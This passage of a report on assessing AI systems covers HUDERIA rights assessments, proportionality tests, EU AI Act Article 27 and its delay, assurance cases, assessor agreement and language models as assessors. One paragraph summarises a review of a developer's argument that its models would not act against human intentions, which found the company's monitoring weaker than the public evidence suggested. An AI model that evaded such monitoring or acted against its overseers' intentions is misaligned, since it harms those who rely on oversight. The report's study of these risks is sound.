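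Taking part in an assessment still doesn't give affected people the power to stop a system. Amsterdam continued with Smart Check after the Participation Council told it to stop, and none of these methods would have required the city to comply. An organisation that wants to give affected people that power has to promise it separately, and should do so before anyone knows what they will say.

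## Weighing rights and arguing from evidence

Assessors of AI systems have adapted methods from human rights law and safety engineering. A rights impact assessment works through the rights a system could affect, drawing on the standard questions lawyers use to decide whether an interference with someone's rights is justified. An assurance case sets out a claim about a system with the evidence for it, following the standard form of argument engineers use to show that a machine is safe enough to use.

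### Working through the rights

Suppose a city's school authority has 20,000 pupils and wants a model to predict which of them will miss more than a tenth of the school year. The model would use attendance records, house moves, family benefits and the records of older siblings. Each September it would flag 1,000 pupils, and staff would contact their families.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers one way to assess such a system. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and its method is voluntary. In a similar example from the document, a regional education authority predicts which students will fail, then gives them extra help or redirects them to vocational courses.

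*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides a similar method for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission published the note in May 2026 but does not treat it as official guidance. Researchers plan and scope the assessment and identify risks, then analyse and manage them. The note also covers participation and includes one questionnaire for researchers and another for project reviewers.

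In HUDERIA's scoping step, a team with both technical and non-technical members describes the system's purpose, its data, how much people intervene, whom it could affect and who is responsible at each stage. The team then looks for risk factors in the system's setting, its design and how the organisation will use it. At the school authority, these might be a history of fining poor families, attendance records that don't separate illness from truancy, and staff who have never worked with a risk score.

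**Severity and likelihood.** The team next lists the possible effects on each right, good and bad. Severity has three parts in HUDERIA: how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether anyone can undo it. The team estimates probability separately. For the attendance score, part of the result might look like this:

| Right | Possible harm | Pupils affected | Can anyone undo it? | Probability |
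|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private life | The authority analyses families' house moves and benefits | 20,000 | Partly, by deleting the data | Certain |
| Non-discrimination | The model flags chronically ill pupils because of their hospital visits | 300 | Mostly, by correcting the record | High |
| Personal security | A letter to both parents tells a violent father where his children now go to school | 2 or 3 | No | Low |

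A team that multiplied the number of pupils by the probability would rank the last row lowest, although it describes the worst harm. HUDERIA therefore suggests that any method of combining these variables should account for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it focuses more on widespread and lasting effects. It also addresses whether a system could do more damage in combination with similar systems elsewhere.

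Under HUDERIA, the team decides whether to use numbers. A model that Mantelero developed with the Catalan data protection authority instead sets four-step scales for the probability of a harm, the share of people exposed to it, its gravity and the effort needed to overcome it. Assessors rate each right separately, so a small benefit to education cannot cancel out a serious risk to someone's safety.

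Early in the process, HUDERIA has a group of "zero questions" about whether the organisation should use AI for this problem. They cover whether existing methods would work better, whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and how someone might misuse the system. The team can then reject the system or decide that the risks are too small to need further assessment. The team can return to the questions when it knows more.

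**Participation.** HUDERIA recommends considering the views of people who are especially at risk or have little influence over the system. Team members also reflect on how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. A team of graduates who never missed school might not think of a teenager who stays at home to look for work or care for a parent. But the organisation decides whether to consult anyone, and the Council of Europe was still developing detailed materials on participation when it published the method in April 2026.

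**Mitigation.** The team should try first to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, and only then to restore people's position or compensate them. The school authority could avoid the danger to the family in hiding by dropping house moves from the data and never sending automatic letters. It could reduce the risk to ill pupils by having staff check medical notes before they ring. If a teacher has already treated a pupil as a truant, the authority can correct the record and tell the teacher. If it has wrongly fined a family, it can return the money. The plan names who will take each step.

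The team repeats the assessment when the system or its surroundings change. For example, the government might tell schools to record lateness as absence, which would make the model's training data out of date, or the city might start using the flags to issue fines.

These steps would probably help a conscientious team notice harms it would otherwise miss, but they would do less to restrain a team that had already decided to buy the model. Most of HUDERIA's advice applies only "as appropriate", and the organisation judges what is appropriate. It also decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks, a question that courts approach more strictly.

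### The proportionality test

An interference with a right is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and not excessive for achieving that aim. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires limits on rights to be proportionate, have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing.

Keeping children in school is a legitimate aim. Suppose that of the 1,000 pupils the model flags, 600 would miss more than a tenth of the year without help, and the other 400 are false positives.

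Using the model is suitable only if it improves attendance, and accurate predictions alone do not show that it does. The authority could call a random half of the flagged families and compare the two groups' absences at the end of the year. If pupils whose families got a call missed 15 days on average and the others missed 18, the calls probably helped. If both groups missed 18 days, the scheme would fail on suitability, however accurate the predictions were.

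Whether the model is necessary depends on the alternatives. Suppose the authority could instead flag the 1,000 pupils with the worst attendance last year, without using family data, and that this would find 560 of the 600. On a strict reading of the test, a less intrusive method rules out the model only if it works equally well, so the model passes because it finds 40 more pupils. On a looser reading, 560 is close enough and the family data is unnecessary. But if the authority could reach all 600 by making 100 extra phone calls, to cover the 1,100 pupils with the worst attendance, it would not need the family data on either reading.

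If those calls are not possible, the last step is to weigh the 40 extra pupils against the intrusion into the lives of 20,000 children and their families. The consequences of a flag also matter, since a fine would hurt the 400 wrongly flagged families far more than a friendly call would. The simple attendance rule followed by a phone call seems proportionate, but analysing every family's benefits to fine more parents does not. Using the full model to offer help is harder to judge, and reasonable assessors could disagree about it.

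The test at least shows where people disagree. In Amsterdam, for example, the city argued mostly that its welfare model was necessary, while the Participation Council objected mainly to the balance.

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make the final step more exact. In a simplified version of his formula, where both rights matter equally in the abstract, the assessor calculates:

W = (I₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × R₂)

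I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with one right, and I₂ is how seriously the other right would suffer without the measure. Each is 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. R₁ and R₂ show how reliable the evidence for each is: 1 if certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if not evidently false. The first right prevails if W is above 1, and the second prevails if W is below 1.

Suppose an assessor considers the full model a moderate and certain interference with privacy, so I₁ × R₁ = 2 × 1 = 2. Long absence would seriously harm the pupils' education, but it is only plausible that the model would prevent it, so I₂ × R₂ = 4 × 1/2 = 2. W is then 1, a stalemate. If the trial of phone calls makes the benefit certain, W falls to 0.5 and the authority may use the model. If the authority fines families, which makes the interference serious, and the benefit remains only plausible, W rises to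 2 and the authority may not use the model.

The arithmetic is easy, but its result depends entirely on the ratings. An assessor who calls the intrusion light instead of moderate gets a different answer from the same facts. An older objection is that the two sides have no common unit. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. People do compare unlike things, as when they accept a longer commute for a quieter street, but that doesn't make one person's ratings more authoritative than another's. The formula is most useful for finding which judgement, if changed, would change the verdict.

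### What the EU requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as software that helps manage the electricity supply, are exempt.

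The organisation has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator. *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a guide by the law firm Timelex, explains that public bodies are encouraged, but not obliged, to consult representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society. Article 27 does not mention proportionality. It also does not require the organisation to wait for the regulator's approval or to abandon a system with serious risks, although other laws may.

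The school authority might not have to carry out the assessment. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education includes admissions, marking, deciding what level of education someone should receive and detecting cheating in exams, but not predicting absence. A lawyer could argue that the score falls under another heading if it affects access to public services. A city that only checked the list could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to do the assessment, even though the score might put a family in danger.

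The assessments were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

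Systems already on the market by the new date can escape the duties until their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. For example, a city that starts using a newly released system for deciding school admissions in January 2028 has to assess it first. A neighbouring city that buys a product first sold in November 2027 may have until August 2030, even though the risk to children is the same. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from a network of digital rights groups and its allies, warns that this gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline.

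### The argument over the questionnaire

Article 27 also requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act, to produce a questionnaire template that makes it simpler for organisations to comply. The template may include an automated tool. The AI Office had not published the template by June 2026.

Something of this kind is needed. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed developers, users and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. A small town that buys one system a year is unlikely to employ a human rights lawyer. A regulator that receives hundreds of assessments also needs to find the same information in each.

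Critics worry that organisations will treat the form as the whole assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the article's scope as too limited and its procedural safeguards as minimal. In a policy brief, CECU argues that the assessments should "go beyond a checklist" by generating debate and making it possible to halt a system. It wants affected people to have real influence, the results to be public, and regulators to have enough resources to review them.

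The 2026 amendments made this worry more specific. Organisations can now refer to their data protection impact assessment, or quote from it, where it already covers what Article 27 requires. EDRi accepts that this could avoid duplication but fears that some organisations will cite the older document and skip the new assessment. Data protection assessments should consider all fundamental rights, but EDRi argues that most concentrate on data security. The school authority's assessment might describe encryption and passwords in detail without mentioning that an ill child could be treated as a truant.

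Mantelero takes a position between the two. At an FRA meeting in 2024 he stressed the importance of expert assessment, according to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). But he also proposes key elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), and his note for the Commission contains two questionnaires. The reviewers' questionnaire is a useful addition because it is meant for a process in which somebody other than the applicant reads the answers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published a five-phase guide. It emphasises structured discussion inside the organisation as well as documentation, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

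How much the form helps depends largely on its questions. The school authority could answer "Have you considered the right to education?" by ticking a box. A better question would be "Which less intrusive method did you reject, and how many more people would the AI system help?" To answer that, the authority would have to compare its model with the attendance rule, which is part of the proportionality test. It could still invent a reason to reject the rule, though, and the law does not require the regulator to check.

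The questionnaire therefore seems worth having, as long as it asks for reasons and comparisons. The critics' stronger point is that even a thoughtful form could become a checklist in practice if nobody has the time or power to reject it once completed. The same could happen to an open-ended assessment of fundamental rights.

### Arguing for fairness claim by claim

Engineers have long used assurance cases, often called safety cases, for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to fairness. Its example is a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes are at high or low risk of hypertension (high blood pressure), for instance within the six months before their next check-up. A clinician sees the prediction and decides what to do.

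An assurance case has a goal, here that the tool is fair. The context limits the goal to a particular use. A case that the tool is fair when advising a clinician about diabetic patients would not cover an insurer that used the same predictions to set prices. The goal is divided into more specific claims, which can be divided again. For example, "The tool is fair" leads to "The tool does not discriminate against patients", and then to "The tool does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients." The lowest claims rest on evidence, such as test results or the minutes of meetings. Readers can challenge a piece of evidence or the step from one claim to another.

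Like context specification, an assurance case turns a broad concern into observable signs. But it also commits its authors to a conclusion, so a reader can object that they have not proved it.

Kaas and colleagues divide a system's life into 12 stages, from planning to retirement, and suggest fairness claims for each. The table shows some of their claims for the diabetes tool, with evidence and example challenges.

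| Claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A suitably diverse team planned the tool | Minutes of the planning meetings | Did patients change any decision, or only attend? |
| The data represent the patients | 42,000 records, selected from 476,000 | Which patients were more likely to be left out? |
| The team dealt fairly with missing data | A description of how it filled the gaps | Were the gaps more common in some groups? |
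| The performance measures suit the use | Accuracy and a statistic called Cohen's kappa | Do these measures reveal differences between groups? |
| Clinicians do not carry an unfair burden | Training records and rules on who is responsible | What happens to a clinician who overrules the tool and is wrong? |

The third claim concerns a technical choice that could affect who gets treatment. The developers filled gaps in patients' records with the average from other patients. Suppose the average body mass index (BMI) is 31 across all patients but 27 in one ethnic group, whose BMI is missing twice as often. The tool would then treat many members of that group as heavier than they are, and might misjudge their risk. An assurance case would have to show that this had not happened, or that it made little difference.

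The fourth claim is the weakest. The developers used accuracy and kappa because they were the default measures in their software. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Kappa corrects this for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients will develop hypertension. A tool that called everyone low-risk would be right 80% of the time, despite being useless. Kappa, unlike accuracy, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For a tool that always answers "low-risk", that is also 80%, so its kappa is (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.

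But neither figure shows whether the tool is fair. If it is right for 810 of 900 patients in one group and 50 of 100 in another, its overall accuracy is 86%, although its predictions for the smaller group are no better than a coin toss. A kappa for all 1,000 patients would also hide the gap. Kaas and colleagues argue that the developers need to justify their choice of measures, and they don't describe any comparison of errors between groups. On this evidence, a reader should not yet accept the claim that the tool is fair.

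The last claim concerns clinicians, whom most fairness tests ignore. Kaas and colleagues ask whether a clinician should treat the prediction like the opinion of a junior colleague or a senior one, and who will monitor the tool. If clinicians have to monitor it without extra time or pay, or take the blame for its mistakes, the tool may be unfair to them even if it is equally accurate for every patient.

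Even if every claim in the table were true, the goal might not follow. Suppose the tool is equally accurate for all groups, but the clinic offers follow-up appointments only on weekday mornings. Patients who cannot take time off work would benefit less from an early warning. A critic could accept all the evidence and still object that the argument lacks a claim about access to treatment. With a checklist, the critic would be looking for a missing item but would have no argument showing why it belonged there.

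Kaas and colleagues offer their 12-stage map as a guide and accept that it is not exhaustive. Nothing prevents a hurried team from copying its claims and attaching whatever documents are available. Their example illustrates the method but is not a finished case, so it cannot show whether the argument made the tool fairer.

### Evidence that supports the claim

The best-known warning about such arguments comes from aviation. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

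Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people who produced it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork to support that belief. BAE Systems had left a large share of the hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ, an independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. A careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

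In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the more general criticism that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks safety analysts should instead try to show how a system could cause harm. A team that had to prove the diabetes tool unfair would compare the groups straight away instead of stopping at 86% accuracy, as a team that had to prove it fair might.

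Defenders of assurance cases reply that the Nimrod case was a bad example of a good method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and focused on the main risks, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". This reply has some merit, but Leveson argues that the method encourages bad safety cases, and a new name would not change the incentives of the people who write them.

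A better answer is to make doubt part of the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that authors list the reasons a claim might be false and gain confidence in it only as they eliminate those reasons. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby similarly want authors to record "defeaters", which are specific doubts about a claim or its evidence, and to show how they resolved each one. For the diabetes tool, a defeater might be "The overall accuracy hides poor results for a small group." Recording defeaters gives authors a reason to look for unfavourable evidence, although they may still prefer doubts they can easily answer.

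Organisations can also have someone else challenge the assurance case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent reviewer, so appointing one is not enough. The reviewer needs time, expertise and access to the evidence, and should not lose future work for reaching an unwelcome verdict. Defenders of assurance cases point out that people who fill in checklists are just as likely to look for convenient answers. An assurance case at least exposes the reasoning to criticism, but there is little experimental evidence that writing one makes a system safer or fairer than using another method would.

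Outside critics may also see only part of the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), working for the evaluation group METR, examined the AI company Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and tentatively agreed, but examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have checked every step of the argument without finding this weakness.

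## Where contextual judgement fails in practice

Two careful assessors can read the same evidence about an AI system and reach different verdicts. If one would approve a benefits model and the other would reject it, the outcome for claimants depends on which assessor the city hired. Assessors using checklists can disagree too, as auditors in New York did about how to apply a simple formula, but contextual assessment allows more disagreement.

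### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 systems. Each approves 80, and they reach the same verdict on 80.

| | Second assessor approves | Second assessor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor approves | 70 | 10 |
| First assessor rejects | 10 | 10 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two people who each approved 80 systems at random would also agree quite often. They would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the systems and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the developers of the diabetes tool used to compare predictions with outcomes, can also compare two assessors:

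κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and 0.375 is well below that range. In the table, the second assessor approves half of the 20 systems that the first rejects.

Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every verdict is the same. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts whether requirements drafted by software supported the ethical principles attached to them. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 90% of the time, but "yes" was so common that chance alone would have produced 88% agreement. The experts may have agreed because the requirements were good, but with so few bad ones, the study could not show whether they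 would have spotted the same faults.

### How much assessors agree

There is little evidence on contextual assessment. Recent studies measure agreement on smaller tasks, such as reading a document or rating an answer. None of the studies described here had two teams separately and fully assess the same deployed system.

The closest study is probably *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). Six people with legal training assessed 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was that the system complied with one article of the EU's AI Act. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. Overall agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two assessors. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong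 conclusions.

Two of the six assessors account for much of the disagreement, because one was consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Training could reduce such inconsistency, for example by having assessors score the same practice cases and compare their reasons.

The five experts in the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also classified two systems under the AI Act. All five considered a tool that ranks CVs to be high-risk. They disagreed about a tool that analyses medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three called it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it and one could not tell. Two systems are too few to estimate how often experts disagree, but it makes a large difference whether a product is banned or regulated.

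Agreement between assessors seems to fall as a task requires more judgement. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into categories. Agreement between pairs, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. It was highest on duties to keep documents and lowest on risks specific to AI, which take more knowledge of the field to recognise. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between two people who classified organisations' responses to AI incidents, but only 0.17 for the category of protections against conflicts of interest.

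The lowest agreement figures come from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using shared instructions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ mainly because the responses differ, and close to 0 when they differ mainly for other reasons, such as who did the rating. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

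More training would probably not have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement. In interviews, they explained their ratings with different but coherent views of good care. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. An average of their scores could describe a response that none of them would recommend.

Defenders of contextual judgement can reply that such disagreement is worth knowing about. A checklist produces more agreement partly because its author has already chosen one view of good care, which everyone who fills it in has to accept. Assessors using contextual judgement can instead publish their disagreement and the reasons for it. This is a good reply, but someone still has to decide whether to release the chatbot when assessors disagree.

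Some evidence also suggests that contextual judgements are not arbitrary. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 members of the public to assess 13 government systems from written scenarios. Participants applied similar values across scenarios while adjusting to the details, and their risk ratings were in line with experts' severity ratings. However, people who are each consistent can still disagree with one another. Participants who noticed bias also did not always prioritise it when considering how to improve the system.

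### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. In almost every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000. Across 136 studies of health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in only 6% to 16%. Formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews, which is a concern for contextual assessment because it relies heavily on interviews.

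An expert may judge the same facts differently from one day to the next, or give too much weight to a vivid story, whereas a formula would give the same answer each time.

These studies could identify the better predictor because they could compare each prediction with what happened, such as whether a prisoner reoffended. Some questions in an AI assessment can be tested the same way. If an assessor predicts that few wrongly flagged households will miss a rent payment, the city can check six months later, and until then it should be wary of a confident guess. But no later event will show whether it was fair to put those households under suspicion to catch more errors. It is not clear what would make one answer to that question better than another, so the research does not show that a formula would do better.

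The research also doesn't show that any particular checklist works. The formulas that beat experts mostly drew on past cases with known outcomes. A points system like Canada's could gain similar support if researchers found that AI systems with higher scores went on to do more harm.

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Contextual assessors look for facts of this kind, such as a city's plan to turn a model for offering help into one for finding fraud. But an expert who is free to overrule a formula may find such exceptions too often.

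### Discretion without much structure in New York

The New York State Comptroller, whose office found the city's enforcement of its hiring law ineffective, has also audited how public agencies govern their own use of AI. An April 2025 audit found state agencies using AI for purposes from prison surveillance to elder care without a clear framework for oversight, according to FingerLakes1.com's *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025). The state's AI policy was eight pages long and had two sentences on bias, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Agencies had to work out much of the rest themselves.

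The Comptroller described the training as "non-existent" and correctly predicted that the state's planned inventory of AI systems would be incomplete. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, reports that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies listed any systems, for a total of 19. The motor vehicles department listed two tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The State Police and the homeland security department both use Dataminr, a service that monitors threats, but the inventory includes only the homeland security department's use.

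Some of these gaps may be legitimate, because agencies can ask the state to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons. But agencies also had to decide whether a system "directly impacts the public", and they could reasonably disagree. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that software for prioritising permit applications might seem like a routine internal tool to one agency and a public matter to another.

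The state updated its policy in March 2025 in response to the audit, and says it has since given agencies more documentation and training. But a June 2026 update leaves agencies to assess risks largely on their own. It removed a rule that had required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess them with the state's technology office.

New York City has similar problems. The Comptroller's first audit, in 2023, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance. A follow-up in August 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI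 governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, is supposed to assess risks and handle complaints, but the city had announced little about its work by the time of the follow-up.

New York's agencies had discretion but little of the structure of a method like Z-Inspection, which has phases, a team and a written report. The audits are therefore weak evidence against well-run contextual assessment. They are better evidence of what governments are likely to get if they tell busy agencies to use their judgement. Even a well-run assessment is of no use for a system that nobody has reported, because it starts by studying the system's setting.

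### Cost and skill

A full contextual assessment takes a lot of work. Marino and colleagues cite estimates, mostly from 2021, that checking one system against the AI Act could take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. The estimates predate the final law and concern compliance, a narrower task than a Z-Inspection. At two and a half days per system, a city with 200 systems would need 500 working days, or more than two full-time assessors for a year. If a team of 15 spent ten days each on every system, the city would need 30,000.

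Interviews about privacy assessments suggest that an open-ended assessment can turn into a checklist when the work becomes routine and time is short. EU law has required organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 professionals from 17 countries who carry out or review such assessments. One said that in 99% of cases a single person handles data protection. Fourteen used methods they had developed themselves. Several said that organisations mostly start the assessment late, when the project is harder to change, and some compared the quicker versions to box-ticking. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the numbers may not be typical.

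Skilled assessors are also scarce. Marino and colleagues found very few experts on the AI Act who were willing and able to do long scoring tasks, so they also accepted people with more general legal training, including students. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used an online tool to classify their own AI systems under the Act. Researchers watched the first 11, and only half of those who later answered a survey felt confident using the tool alone. They struggled with terms such as "safety component", which other EU laws define differently. Among the other 67 employees, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. The study did not measure how many people chose the right category.

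According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors of the most advanced AI models generally have only a fraction of the developers' staff and computing power. They also use different scoring rules and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare.

The usual way to limit the work of contextual assessment is to reserve full assessments for the systems that could do the most harm. Organisations can also share some of the work. Wairimu and colleagues interviewed a professional who carries out "umbrella" assessments of cloud services, which are used in negotiations with the provider and are not tied to a single customer. Each organisation would then have to study only its own staff and routines.

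Reserving the full assessment for some systems is sensible, but someone has to decide which ones get it, usually with a short form. Two of the professionals warned that people can fill in these forms wrongly and so avoid the longer assessment. A team may answer "no" when asked whether its project uses personal data because it has a narrow idea of what counts. That mistake is harder to make when the form asks about names, photographs and fingerprints.

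### Language models as assessors

Software could make assessments much cheaper. Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same excerpts that the legal experts had scored. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Newer models can probably do better.

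Some models were too lenient. One, o3 mini, scored 54% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 2% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient, but its scores became less accurate on the other measures. A lenient model could approve thousands of weak systems in a week, compared with perhaps a few dozen over a lenient human assessor's career.

High agreement with people can also be weak evidence of good judgement. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used one model to draft requirements and another to judge them. The judge agreed with the experts' majority on whether each of 37 requirements was correct, but the majority had rated all 37 highly, so a judge that always gave high ratings would have done equally well. The model agreed with the majority on clarity 31 times, but would have agreed 35 times if it had always answered "clear".

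Models seem better at applying clear rules than vague ones. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk really were. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, which the Act does not clearly distinguish.

Both human and AI assessors can be inconsistent. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a language model agreed with each of the two human classifiers more than they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88 compared with 0.76. Models also don't get tired, but they can give different answers to the same question. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI classification in public services, ran an unchanged system five times, and 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. Changing the configuration had a larger effect. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet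 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. An organisation could try several configurations and keep the one that approved its system, while truthfully reporting that that configuration was about as accurate as the others.

A more basic limitation is that a model usually assesses only what an organisation has written down. The tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested looks for 44 facts about a system, such as how independently it acts. It found 15 facts about the two systems, with a quotation to support each, and the majority of experts accepted all of them. But 38 of the 44 facts remained unknown for one system and 39 for the other, because the documentation did not include them. A person could ask the organisation for them. Models therefore look useful for finding facts and drafting questions, but they would not have found that the rail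 operator's screeners have two minutes per application unless somebody had recorded it.

### Choosing the assessor and the purpose

Inconsistency between assessors is more dangerous when an organisation can choose among them. In the 100-system example, each assessor approves 80. If every organisation could take a rejected system to the other assessor without disclosing the first verdict, 90 systems would be approved, even though both assessors were honest.

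Often there is no outside assessor. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the organisations that provide or use AI systems classify them and assess their risks themselves. An organisation that also describes its system's purpose, as the city did with its summary of public comments, can influence the verdict before the assessment begins. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems as a whole, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. However, more than 66% of the audits were only proposals or concepts, so this finding reflects what researchers have designed more than what companies do.

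Even independent assessors need the developer's cooperation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have called for a "safe harbour" to protect those who do this work.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification by bodies with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. Because industry could capture these bodies too, the paper also recommends that they disclose their methods and conflicts, and that someone regularly check whether different certifiers reach consistent verdicts. A regulator could go further by assigning assessors itself and publishing every verdict, so that companies could not shop around for a favourable assessor.

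People who assess their own system have a conflict of interest whether they use a checklist or contextual judgement, but outsiders can catch a false checklist answer more easily than a biased account.

### People with little time or power

Contextual methods depend on involving the people a system affects, but organisations often leave them out. Of the 21 professionals who discussed this with Wairimu and colleagues, 11 said they rarely or never involved the people whose data was at stake, and five said they did. Six consulted an employee council, which can speak for staff but not for customers. The reasons for leaving people out included cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in involving them. The professionals also worried about "assessment fatigue" when they discussed merging several assessments into one.

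The people left out may have even less energy for the process. A claimant who looks after two children is unlikely to attend four workshops about an algorithm, and claimants who do attend may stop coming if nothing changes.

Defenders can answer that taking part need not be so demanding. Some of the professionals used surveys and focus groups, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' study gave useful judgements after a short introduction and a worked example. Organisations can also hold evening meetings. These measures help with tiredness and cost, but they would not have given Amsterdam's Participation Council the power to stop Smart Check.

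### Systems without a fixed purpose

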